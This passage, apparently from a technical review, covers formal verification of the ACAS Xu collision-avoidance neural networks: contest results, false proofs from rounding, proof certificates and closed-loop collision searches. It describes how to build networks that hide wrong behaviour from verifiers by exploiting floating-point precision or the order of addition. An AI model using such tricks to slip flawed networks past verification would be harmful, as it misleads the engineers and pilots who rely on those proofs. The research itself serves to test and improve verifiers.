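The 47 refutations do not mean that the networks have more faults than Katz and colleagues found. Without the two false counterexamples, the 2017 results were 132 proofs, 34 refutations and five timeouts. The contest adds 15 checks by running properties 2, 3 and 4 on networks that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out. If the other 2017 answers are correct, the timeouts and the additional checks account for seven proofs and 13 refutations. ReluVal had already proved property 1, which covers four of the five timeouts, so at least 12 of the 13 refutations must come from the additional checks, where nobody had claimed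 that the property should hold.

The two tools without a GPU help separate the effects of algorithms and hardware. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for counterexamples and computes bounds with adjustable slopes, but never splits a problem into cases. It proved 54 of the 139 properties, while nnenum, which does split, proved all of them on the same type of machine. The tools differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that most of these proofs require splitting but not a GPU.

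The contribution of faster machines to the total gain since 2017 is harder to estimate, because Reluplex was not in the contest. Property 9 took Reluplex 28 hours in 2017 and ReluVal 4.3 hours in 2018, and now takes at most 116 seconds. Changes in both algorithms and machines have made the check at least 850 times faster than in 2017 and 135 times faster than in 2018. The real gain may be much larger, because the contest report gives only the number of checks each tool solved within the time limit.

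Three tools got perfect scores, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best ones. Another benchmark in the contest, ReluSplitter, makes old problems harder, including some from ACAS Xu. It rewrites a network to compute the same function with more ReLUs that bounds alone cannot show to be active or inactive. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its checks, while PyRAT solved 94.

### Vibecheck

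An AI model wrote much of Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who also entered nnenum, created it over two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call Vibecheck "vibe-coded", an informal term for software that an AI model writes from people's descriptions of what they want.

Vibecheck combines methods from earlier tools, including zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and bounds with adjustable slopes. It also has a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". It came second overall in the 2026 contest, with 2,278.6 points to alpha-beta-CROWN's 2,344.0, while nnenum came eleventh. Bak is also one of the contest's organisers.

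Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers from Vibecheck. They can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they would notice a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample to the same property.

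## Can the verifier's answer be trusted?

Running a counterexample through the network shows whether it is real. This check would have exposed Reluplex's two false counterexamples to property 2. There is no such check for a "proved" answer, so it is only as reliable as the verifier's arithmetic and code.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds the result of every operation. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, adding 1 to $2^{53}$ gives $2^{53}$. Each error is tiny, but Reluplex can need millions of pivots on a large network, and every pivot starts from the rounded results of the previous ones. If a bound is slightly too tight, the solver may discard a case that contains a real counterexample.

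Katz and colleagues took precautions against numerical error. Their program avoided dividing by very small numbers where possible, and after every 5,000 pivots it measured the accumulated error by putting the current values into the original equations and adding up the discrepancies. If the total exceeded $10^{-6}$, the program rebuilt the tableau from the original equations, using a much shorter series of pivots. Most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer. They wrote that these measures increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. A small error when measured does not show that every earlier bound was correct.

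Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can break verified results in practice. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier built on Gurobi, which they used to prove the local robustness of networks that classify small images. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust.
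2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the image closest to a different classification.
3. Add random changes of up to two ten-millionths per pixel, staying within the permitted range, until rounding errors in the network's own computation change the classification.

Jia and Rinard tried this attack on 64 images with five implementations of the same kind of network, and 82 of the 320 attempts succeeded. The attack worked on 32 images with a fast implementation that has larger rounding errors, and on eight with the most resistant implementation.

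The attack looks for inputs where the network's decision is almost a tie. An encounter between aircraft is unlikely to produce such an input by chance, so the practical risk for ACAS Xu is probably much smaller than these numbers suggest. But a proof is meant to hold for every input, including unlikely ones.

Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin against rounding errors, such as proving the property for a slightly larger region than necessary, guarantees nothing unless someone also works out how large those errors can get. A sounder approach is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. Some tools based on bound propagation do this. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim floating-point soundness when the tool runs on an ordinary processor.

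### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic proves something about a function on the real numbers, but an aircraft would run a program that rounds. That program's result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. In double precision, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. Each node in an ACAS Xu network adds as many as 51 numbers, in an order determined by the software and hardware.

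Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this difference. In one, a node computes $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. The result determines whether the network classifies handwritten digits normally or wrongly, and its accuracy was 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other. A second network was sensitive to the order of addition. On the same graphics processor with the same software library, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

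All ten verifier set-ups tested, including three that used beta-CROWN, a component of alpha-beta-CROWN, missed the network whose hidden behaviour depends on floating-point precision. They also missed the hardest of the three networks whose hidden behaviour depends on the order of operations, although that behaviour did not appear in any of the eight computing environments tried. More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the real-number versions of these networks behave normally.

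The networks that Szász and colleagues studied were sabotaged, and a network trained on the ACAS Xu table is unlikely to contain anything similar. In an ACAS Xu network, changing the order of addition should alter only the last digits of the scores, which matters when two advisories are nearly tied. Their work is more relevant to a network from an untrusted supplier.

They point out that bound propagation is reliable for the running network if the order, precision and rounding of the arithmetic are fixed and the verifier follows them exactly, but they do not offer a verifier that solves the problem. Meeting these conditions seems feasible for ACAS Xu, because each network is small enough to run on a single processor core in a fixed order.

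The verifier would need to know those details, though, and according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the usual file format for networks, ONNX, does not record enough of them. A few researchers have instead written the network as a program, usually in C, and verified that. Another option, which Jia and Rinard describe, is to restrict weights and node values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are coarse enough, rounding to them can remove all numerical error, so the verifier and the running network compute exactly the same result.

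### Wrong answers in the 2026 contest

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result.

| Tool | Incorrect results, all benchmarks | Incorrect results, ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 46 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 0 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0 |
| ACT | 10 | 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 1 | 0 |
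| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 0 |

The error counts include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. The counterexample errors are less dangerous because a quick check exposes them. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that formatted them for output. nnenum's error on ACAS Xu must involve a property that does not hold, since nnenum correctly proved all 139 that do. It either declared that property proved or gave an invalid counterexample.

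When two tools disagree, the organisers side with the one that claims a violation if its counterexample is valid. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's conditions for a violation by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could therefore prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it met the conditions exactly. The organisers checked this by running the input through the network with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime. If the input was valid but the output missed the conditions by up to $10^{-4}$, the tool still earned its points, but the result did not count against another tool's proof.

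ONNX Runtime also rounds, so the rule does not settle every case. A counterexample that exists only because of rounding could still overrule a proof that is correct for real numbers.

The scoring also cannot distinguish a proof from a good guess. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports UNSAT if none of those outputs violates the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, SobolBox earned full points for 115 such answers and received no penalties.

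Test sets with known answers make false proofs easier to catch. One such set, SAT ReLU, contains networks built from 100 logic formulas, much as in Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness proof. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the correct verdicts are known in advance. The verifier SuperSimple got 14 verdicts wrong, and CORA got one wrong.

Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, follows an idea from *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Some of its problems contain a planted counterexample that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. If a tool reports "proved" on one of these, it is known to be wrong, even if no other tool finds the counterexample. The 2026 version has 60 problems on two networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN, whose own team proposed the benchmark, proved 14, refuted 45 and got one wrong. NeuralSAT got eight wrong, while Vibecheck proved 14, refuted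 39 and made no errors. The organisers plan to explore scoring tools against known answers in future contests.

Passing such tests makes a verifier more credible, but it may still be wrong about the next network.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A stronger remedy is to have the verifier output a proof that another program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou to produce such a proof, called a *certificate*, with each UNSAT answer. The checker is far simpler than Marabou, so there is much less code to trust.

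The certificates use Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear constraints. Write the equations as $AV=0$, where $V$ lists the variables and each has a lower and an upper bound in $l$ and $u$. If no values satisfy all the constraints, then there is a list of weights $w$ such that

$$w^{\mathsf T}AV<0\quad\text{for every } V \text{ with } l\le V\le u.$$

Some weighted sum of the equations is negative for all permitted values, although the equations require it to be zero. Checking the weights takes only multiplication and addition, even when finding them takes a long search.

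The two-node network from the Reluplex example is small enough to do by hand. Take the property proved there, that the output $y$ stays below 0.5 when the input $x$ is between −0.4 and 0.4. A counterexample would need $y\ge 0.5$ and would have to satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_1:&\quad x-b_1=0\\
E_2:&\quad -x-b_2=0\\
E_3:&\quad f_1+f_2-y=0
\end{aligned}
$$

If the first node is active, it adds the equation $b_1-f_1=0$ ($E_4$), and if the second is active, it adds $b_2-f_2=0$ ($E_5$). An inactive node instead has $f=0$.

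| First node | Second node | Equations to add up | Sum | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $E_1+E_2+E_3+E_4+E_5$ | $-y$ | −0.5 |
| active | inactive | $E_1+E_3+E_4$ | $x+f_2-y$ | 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| inactive | active | $E_2+E_3+E_5$ | $-x+f_1-y$ | 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| inactive | inactive | $E_3$ | $f_1+f_2-y$ | −0.5 |

Each sum should be zero but is always negative, and the four rows cover every combination of states, so no counterexample exists. The weights here are all 0 or 1, but in general they can be any numbers.

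A real certificate is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split on a ReLU. Each final case, or leaf, usually has its own list of weights. The tree can also contain *lemmas*, which record bounds that Marabou derived from a ReLU instead of splitting on it. In the example, if the first node is active, $E_1+E_2$ gives $-b_1-b_2=0$. Since $b_1$ is at least zero, $b_2$ cannot be positive, so $f_2=0$. With this lemma, a single case replaces the first two rows.

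During its search, Marabou keeps a list of weights for each bound that shows how the bound follows from the original equations. It can update this list whenever the bound changes because pivots only combine equations. The checker then confirms that the tree starts from the right problem, that every split covers both states of a ReLU, that every lemma follows a permitted rule, and that every leaf contains a contradiction. The checker never has to divide, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

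### Certificates for the ACAS Xu networks

Isac and colleagues ran the extended Marabou on properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks. It returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries, and the certificates had 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker accepted all but 77 leaves, a failure rate of about one in 19,000. Every leaf passed for 97 of the 113 UNSAT queries.

cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, proved each of the 77 failed leaves UNSAT in less than 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right even where its certificates were wrong, and the certificate errors probably came from rounding. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking one usually took considerably less time than the original proof.

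These certificates do not cover Marabou's simplification of each problem, which happens before it starts recording the proof, so a mistake in that step would go unnoticed. Isac and colleagues also had to switch off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs. According to Wu and colleagues, certificates still worked with only some of Marabou's features in version 2.0. If the 2026 contest results are correct, at least 134 of the 180 properties hold, so at least 21 true ones had no certificate in this experiment. A certificate also applies only to the real-number network, so it does not prove that the property holds for the program on the aircraft.

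Certificates can also become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. A method that always produced short certificates would prove that NP equals coNP, which is a major open problem in computer science.

The checker could have bugs. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) was a first step towards ruling them out. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker whose central step has a machine-checked proof in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The proof shows that if the weights pass the check, the verification problem has no solution. A separate pen-and-paper proof shows how to convert Marabou's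 weights into the form the checker needs. An error in the conversion should matter less, because the checker tests the converted weights and would reject bad ones.

NeuralSAT's developers have published a method for generating and checking proofs, so Marabou is no longer the only tool with work on certificates. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal for the contest, but the 2026 rules did not require them. Confidence in the 139 ACAS Xu instances proved that year comes mainly from agreement between tools, since five tools proved all 139 and no tool produced a valid counterexample to any of them.

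## Do networks with proved properties keep aircraft apart?

Networks with proved properties do not always keep aircraft apart. Bak and Tran found encounters in which the original 45 networks steer an aircraft into a near mid-air collision (NMAC), even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. Other researchers have proved that the aircraft stay apart at certain fixed speeds, and for simplified systems such as HCAS.

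The ten properties could not show whether the networks keep aircraft apart, because they are open-loop. Each covers a single advisory, while an encounter that begins ten nautical miles away can involve 60 or more in a row. A series of advisories that each look reasonable can still end in a collision, for example if the system keeps switching between left and right. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, list this cumulative effect among the main challenges for verification.

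A closed-loop proof therefore needs a model of the flight in addition to the network. The model specifies how fast the ownship turns, how soon it responds and what the intruder may do. Every such proof must limit the intruder's behaviour, because no system can guarantee separation from a faster aircraft that keeps steering towards the ownship.

### Advisories that leave a way out

One approach reduces closed-loop safety to a property of single advisories. If the ownship can still avoid the intruder and every advisory preserves that ability, the aircraft never collide, however long the encounter lasts. The difficult part is determining which advisories preserve it.

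Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had derived such conditions by 2017 to check the ACAS X table for vertical advisories. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) adapted them to networks for VerticalCAS (VCAS). These networks were larger than the VCAS networks described earlier, with six hidden layers of 45 nodes, and took the intruder's vertical speed as an additional input.

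The conditions start from the ownship's path. If it has vertical speed $v_0$ and accelerates at a rate $a$ until it reaches the advised speed $v$, its height after $t$ seconds, measured from where it started, is

$$
h(t)=
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{a}{2}t^2+v_0t & \text{if } 0\le t<\dfrac{v-v_0}{a}\\[2ex]
vt-\dfrac{(v-v_0)^2}{2a} & \text{if } t\ge\dfrac{v-v_0}{a}
\end{cases}
$$

The first line applies while the aircraft is still accelerating, and the second applies once it has reached the advised speed.

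Suppose the ownship is descending at 30 feet per second and receives an advisory to climb at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute). With an acceleration of 8 feet per second squared, a quarter of gravity, it sinks another 56 feet before it starts to climb. An intruder flying level 150 feet below the starting height would then be 94 feet below it, which is an NMAC if the aircraft are also close horizontally. The advisory is therefore unsafe if they lose horizontal separation after three seconds, but by ten seconds the ownship is 211 feet above the intruder and still climbing.

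The network's inputs include the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation but not their closing speed, so the inputs are not enough to calculate when the aircraft will regain it. Julian and colleagues assumed the worst case, that the aircraft never regain horizontal separation.

An unsafe advisory may still be acceptable if the system can correct it in time. Julian and colleagues call an advisory *safeable* if it is safe to follow throughout, or if a stronger or reversed advisory one second later can still prevent the NMAC. They require that the network never give an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists.

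Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, but the boundaries of the unsafe regions are parabolas. Julian and colleagues replaced the curves with straight segments that slightly enlarged the regions, divided the ownship's vertical speed into 100 ranges, and cut each region into thin slices of time. Reluplex ran the resulting 42,032 queries in 11 hours on nine threads and found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, or about 9%. In two thirds of these counterexamples, the network advised "clear of conflict".

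Some of the counterexamples reveal real problems, such as a network advising "clear of conflict" when a collision is imminent. Many others lie on the boundary between two advisories. In one example, only a descent is safeable on one side of a point and only a climb on the other, so the network would have to switch at exactly that point. A network that approximates a table will always switch slightly too early or too late. Julian and colleagues therefore suggested a looser requirement that covers only states where at least two advisories are safeable. Each counterexample is also a single state, and the search did not check whether an encounter could ever lead to it.

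### Following every possible encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer addressed that gap by starting at the beginning of an encounter and computing everything that could follow:

1. Divide the possible states into small cells, and use ReluVal to find every advisory that the network might give somewhere in each cell.
2. Mark all the cells in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each marked cell and each of its possible advisories, compute limits on where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps with those limits.
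4. Repeat the third step until it marks an NMAC cell or the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing and contains no NMAC cells, further steps cannot add any, so the guarantee has no time limit. The method treats every advisory that is possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it, so it may mark states that can never occur. Reaching an NMAC cell therefore does not prove that aircraft using the real system can collide.

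The VCAS analysis used the smaller networks described earlier, which assume a level intruder. It covered 653,600 cells, and ReluVal took 5.5 hours of processor time. The analysis proved the system safe as long as the ownship's acceleration stays within 5 feet per second squared of the expected value, which is 12.2 for an ordinary climb. With a tolerance of 6, an NMAC became reachable.

The proof failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. If an intruder is just above, the system advises a descent. A pilot still following an older advisory to climb may pass through the intruder's altitude. The system then reverses its advice, and the same thing can happen again. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that prevents a second reversal, after which no NMAC was reachable.

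HCAS was harder to analyse because turning flight is nonlinear. Its networks were retrained to take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates instead of a distance and an angle, which gave tighter limits on the motion. The analysis used 74.1 million cells, and ReluVal took 227 hours of processor time. At the fixed HCAS speeds, with exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight, the aircraft are at least 1,046 feet apart at every check. The checks are one second apart, and at these speeds the distance can shrink by at most 385 feet in that time, so it cannot drop below 500 feet between checks.

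Even a small deviation in the turn rates broke this guarantee by making an NMAC reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks on a table with a lower penalty for alerts. These networks tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second by both aircraft, but they alerted more often. Initial attempts to prove safety for two aircraft of equal speed failed.

When the analysis allowed for sensor errors of up to 5% of the distance, many cells permitted both a strong left and a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals. ReluVal also took about a hundred times as long.

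### The original networks at fixed speeds

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the problem by fixing the ownship's speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600, whereas the original ACAS Xu networks accept a range of speeds. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so only the five networks for τ = 0 are needed. The intruder appears 8,000 feet away and flies straight.

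Clavière and colleagues divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 small boxes. For each box, they computed limits on the aircraft's positions throughout the encounter, not just once per second, and used ReluVal to bound the networks' outputs. If this did not prove a box safe, they divided it further, up to twice. After 12 days, they had proved 90.3% of the initial states safe. The other 9.7% were undecided, so they may or may not lead to collisions. The share proved safe was lowest, at about 75%, when the intruder was ahead and to one side. Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller in the undecided states.

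In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues got better results with star sets, the exact set representation used by the tools NNV and nnenum. They chose ten encounters with fixed speeds, including a head-on approach and two tail chases, and let the ownship's starting position vary by 5,000 feet to either side and 200 feet forwards or backwards. Both tools proved the ownship safe in all ten encounters.

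A set of positions can cross the boundary between two advisories, so the analysis has to follow several branches. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues limited the number of branches by pairing each set only with the advisory that produced it, rather than with every advisory. In their example with two possible advisories at each step, this leaves 512 sets after ten steps instead of 781,250.

NNV took an average of 39 hours per encounter, and nnenum took less than three minutes. This is partly because nnenum divides the starting region only where necessary and approximates the aircraft's motion with linear equations fitted to simulations, whereas NNV bounds the nonlinear equations directly. The tools also did not model exactly the same flights. In one tail chase, their simulated ownship positions differed by an average of 243 feet sideways, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute to possible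 differences in the solvers and motion models.

These proofs cover a few combinations of speeds, and the ten encounters also assume a new advisory every two seconds instead of every second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues intended them as test cases for verification tools, not as full coverage of the system.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove the original networks safe for the whole range of speeds, distances and directions. They made assumptions that favour the system:

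- Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.
- The sensors are perfect.
- The ownship follows each advisory immediately and at exactly the advised turn rate. When the advisory is clear of conflict, it flies straight.
- Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the networks' range.

A real system would also have to handle noise, delays and turning intruders, so a system that fails even without them offers no general guarantee when they are present.

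Bak and Tran first made the search manageable by changing the system to round the state to a grid before running a network, initially with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then gives a single advisory for each grid cell, which a computer can find by running the network once, without reasoning about its ReLUs. This works for networks of any size or type, as long as the number of cells stays manageable.

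They then worked backwards from the collisions. During one second at a fixed turn rate $u$, the positions and velocities of the two aircraft change by a linear rule, which a computer can reverse exactly:

$$x(t-1)=e^{-A_u}\,x(t)$$

Here $x$ lists the positions and velocities, and the matrix $A_u$ describes the motion at that turn rate. The search has four steps:

1. Divide all possible collision states into pieces. The initial grid gave 1,267,200.
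2. For each piece, compute the states one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the grid cells in that set, and keep only the cells where they give the advisory that leads towards the collision.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no cells remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart.

If no cells remain for any piece, the rounded system is safe. If the search gets back to a valid starting state, the rounded system has a collision. In that case, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the original networks avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and searched again.

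On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision with the first grid in less than a minute. The aircraft also collided in the replay with the original networks.

### A turn into the intruder's path

In one of these encounters, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second (68 knots) and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (652 knots), at the same altitude. If both held course and speed, the intruder would pass about 4,300 feet away, behind the ownship and to its right. But the networks advise the ownship to turn right.

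| Time (seconds) | Distance (feet) | Bearing of intruder | Relative heading | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | 165° | −17° | clear of conflict |
| 7 | 54,540 | 166° | −17° | weak right |
| 17 | 44,683 | −179° | −2° | weak right |
| 37 | 24,891 | −147° | 28° | weak right |
| 54 | 7,604 | −120° | 53° | strong right |
| 58 | 3,418 | −107° | 65° | weak right |
| 60 | 1,299 | −101° | 68° | strong right |
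| 61 | 254 | −77° | 71° | strong right |

Bearings are positive to the left and negative to the right. Over 54 seconds, the ownship turns right by 88 degrees, which takes it back towards the intruder's path. The networks never reverse the turn, and the aircraft end up 254 feet apart, inside the 500-foot limit.

The other collisions have different causes. In one, the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding an advisory not to turn. In another, the encounter lasts 159 seconds and the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and its bearing jumps from −180° to 180°. At that moment, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider the jump in bearing the likely cause.

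They also looked for conditions under which the system would be safe. Using a finer grid, they proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system is safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second (592 knots) or more. Most unmanned aircraft cannot fly that fast, and the proof does not cover the original, unrounded networks. With the ownship at 964 feet per second, the original networks again failed to prevent a collision, this time in an encounter where the aircraft started at different altitudes.

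But rounding could be part of a real system. Bak and Tran point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, which could make it easier to certify, though it usually performs slightly worse. At the fixed speeds used for HCAS, their method proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute.

### Is the network or the table at fault?

The title of Bak and Tran's paper attributes these collisions to the neural network compression, but they report no such search on the lookup table. Their result therefore does not show whether the compression introduced the collisions or the table would also have led to them.

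The table may also be at fault. It accepts a small risk of collision to reduce alerts, and it did not prevent every NMAC in the 2018 simulations either. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), citing earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues, report in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the original proposal for ACAS X was also unsafe in some situations. The collision with the slow intruder points more clearly to the network, since the table should not treat −180° and 180° differently.

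Replaying the collisions with the table's advisories would be a simple first test. A full backward search should also be possible, because the table already rounds each state to the nearest grid point.

The collisions do not contradict the earlier proofs, because those proofs cover other situations. None of the ten properties covers any state in the trajectory above. The four properties that apply to many networks, for example, require an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second, but this ownship flies at 114. The closed-loop proofs at fixed speeds also cover different encounters.

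The collisions also do not show that the networks would perform badly in ordinary traffic. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, drawn evenly from the full operating range, with both aircraft at the same altitude, and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07. Most collisions involved a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder, a combination that may be rare in real traffic.

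But the simulations missed some of the failures that the backward search found, so their low collision rate did not reliably show which speeds were safe. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, the slowest intruder in any collision flew at 928 feet per second and the fastest ownship at 452. The search found collisions with intruders as slow as 390 feet per second and ownships as fast as 882.

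### Intruders that turn

In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) turned the problem into eight benchmarks of increasing difficulty. The easiest vary only one aspect of the encounter, such as the intruder's starting position. The hardest varies the intruder's position, heading and speed, as well as the ownship's speed. They ran a million simulations of each benchmark.

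In the hardest benchmark, with both aircraft at the same altitude, the networks had 8 collisions per million encounters when the intruder flew straight. When it turned steadily, the rate rose to between 411 and 599, depending on the direction and strength of the turn. That is at least 50 times as many, even though the intruder was not trying to hit the ownship. (The results table labels its figures both as percentages and as collisions per million. They must be percentages, since a million simulations cannot produce 0.0008 of a collision.)

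Sheikhi and Bak also propose variants with position errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns, delays of up to a quarter of a second, and a detailed model of an F-16 fighter in place of the simplified aircraft. They thought the tools of 2023 could not fully verify the hardest benchmark. Simulations had already found collisions in it, so no tool could prove it safe, only determine which encounters are safe.

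### Proofs without a time limit

Teuber and colleagues do this for VCAS, using *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for systems that combine a program with continuous motion. In this logic, a safety statement has the form

$$\text{start}\;\rightarrow\;[(\text{control};\,\text{motion})^*]\;\text{safe}$$

It means that if the start condition holds, the system is safe after any number of rounds of control and motion. The star stands for "any number", so one proof covers flights of every length. Such a proof relies on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every round and rules out a collision.

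A neural network is too complicated to analyse directly in this logic, so Teuber and colleagues split the task. They began with the rules that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe, which allow several advisories in most situations. An ordinary network verifier then only has to show that the network always chooses one of them:

$$\text{invariant}(s)\;\rightarrow\;\text{allowed}(s,N(s))$$

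where $N(s)$ is the network's advisory in state $s$. If this holds for every state, the safety proof for the rules also applies to the network. The closed-loop question has become an open-loop property again, but one derived from the physics of the encounter instead of chosen by hand.

Teuber and colleagues approximated the rules' curved boundaries with straight lines, as the 2019 work on safeable advisories had done, but then checked each apparent counterexample against the exact curves. They could do this because the network is linear wherever the same ReLUs are active. Their method also avoids examining the same inputs repeatedly. It needed about 19,000 queries, while a simpler way of splitting the rules could have produced up to 39 trillion.

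They tested eight VCAS networks of 270 ReLUs each, with intruders in level flight. The networks for a previous advisory of "do not climb" or "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network to list every region with a counterexample. The number of these regions ranged from 5,259 to 49,428. In one encounter, the network switched from an earlier advisory to climb to one to descend, which led to an avoidable NMAC six seconds later. When the intruder could climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples.

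The analysis behind the guarantee left out "clear of conflict", the advisory involved in most of the 2019 counterexamples. The six failures do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VCAS, which covered smaller networks and only encounters that develop from the start of the alerting period. Teuber and colleagues allowed any starting state in which the invariant holds, including states that a network's own earlier advisories might have prevented.

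More recent work still deals mostly with simpler control problems or shorter periods. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) reports replacing its intended property with two easier ones because CORA does not support unlimited time and Marabou does not support differential equations. One of the easier properties leaves out the drone's overall motion, and the other has a time limit. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to closed-loop systems. One of its test controllers has 300 ReLUs in three hidden layers, the same number as a single ACAS Xu network, and must keep a system within limits for 20 steps. An ACAS Xu encounter can last several times as long and involve switching between networks. The ACAS Xu benchmark that Ladner and colleagues used in the 2026 contest still consists of the ten open-loop properties, so perfect scores on it do not measure progress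 on closed-loop safety.

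## Can a stored piece of the table correct the network's errors?

A stored piece of the table can correct the network's errors wherever the table has an answer. Engineers can compare the network with the table in every state, store the table's answers for the states where the two disagree, and have the aircraft check that store before it runs the network. Researchers call the store a *safety net*. Bak and Tran found collisions but did not establish whether the network or the table was at fault. A complete safety net rules out the network as the cause, because the system does what the table would do.

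Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed this design for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They objected that the ten Reluplex properties have no explicit link to the collision-avoidance standard and are not enough for certification. They instead required the system to give the same advisory as the table.

### A net for eight states

Suppose a table covers only eight states, with an intruder on the left or right at one of four distances.

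| Distance (feet) | Left: table | Left: network | Right: table | Right: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | strong right | strong right | strong left | strong left |
| 4,000 | strong right | **weak right** | strong left | strong left |
| 6,000 | weak right | weak right | weak left | **clear of conflict** |
| 8,000 | clear of conflict | clear of conflict | clear of conflict | clear of conflict |

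The network is wrong in two states, so the net stores the correct advice for both: strong right for an intruder 4,000 feet away on the left, and weak left for one 6,000 feet away on the right. In flight, the system checks the net first. If the intruder is 4,000 feet away on the left, the system finds the entry and advises strong right. If the intruder is 2,000 feet away on the left, the net has no entry, so the system runs the network, which gives the same answer as the table. The system now gives the correct advice in all eight states without retraining the network.

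A worse network would only need a longer list. If the network were wrong in all eight states, the list would be a full copy of the table.

But a real intruder can also be at 4,700 feet, which has no entry in the table. The 2021 and 2026 designs handle such states differently.

### Checking the space between grid values

Damour and colleagues divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. A box passes if

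$$\text{advisories}_{\text{network}}(\text{box})\;\subseteq\;\text{advisories}_{\text{table}}(\text{box})$$

so every advisory that the network can give anywhere in the box must be one that the table gives at a corner. Boxes that do not pass go into the safety net.

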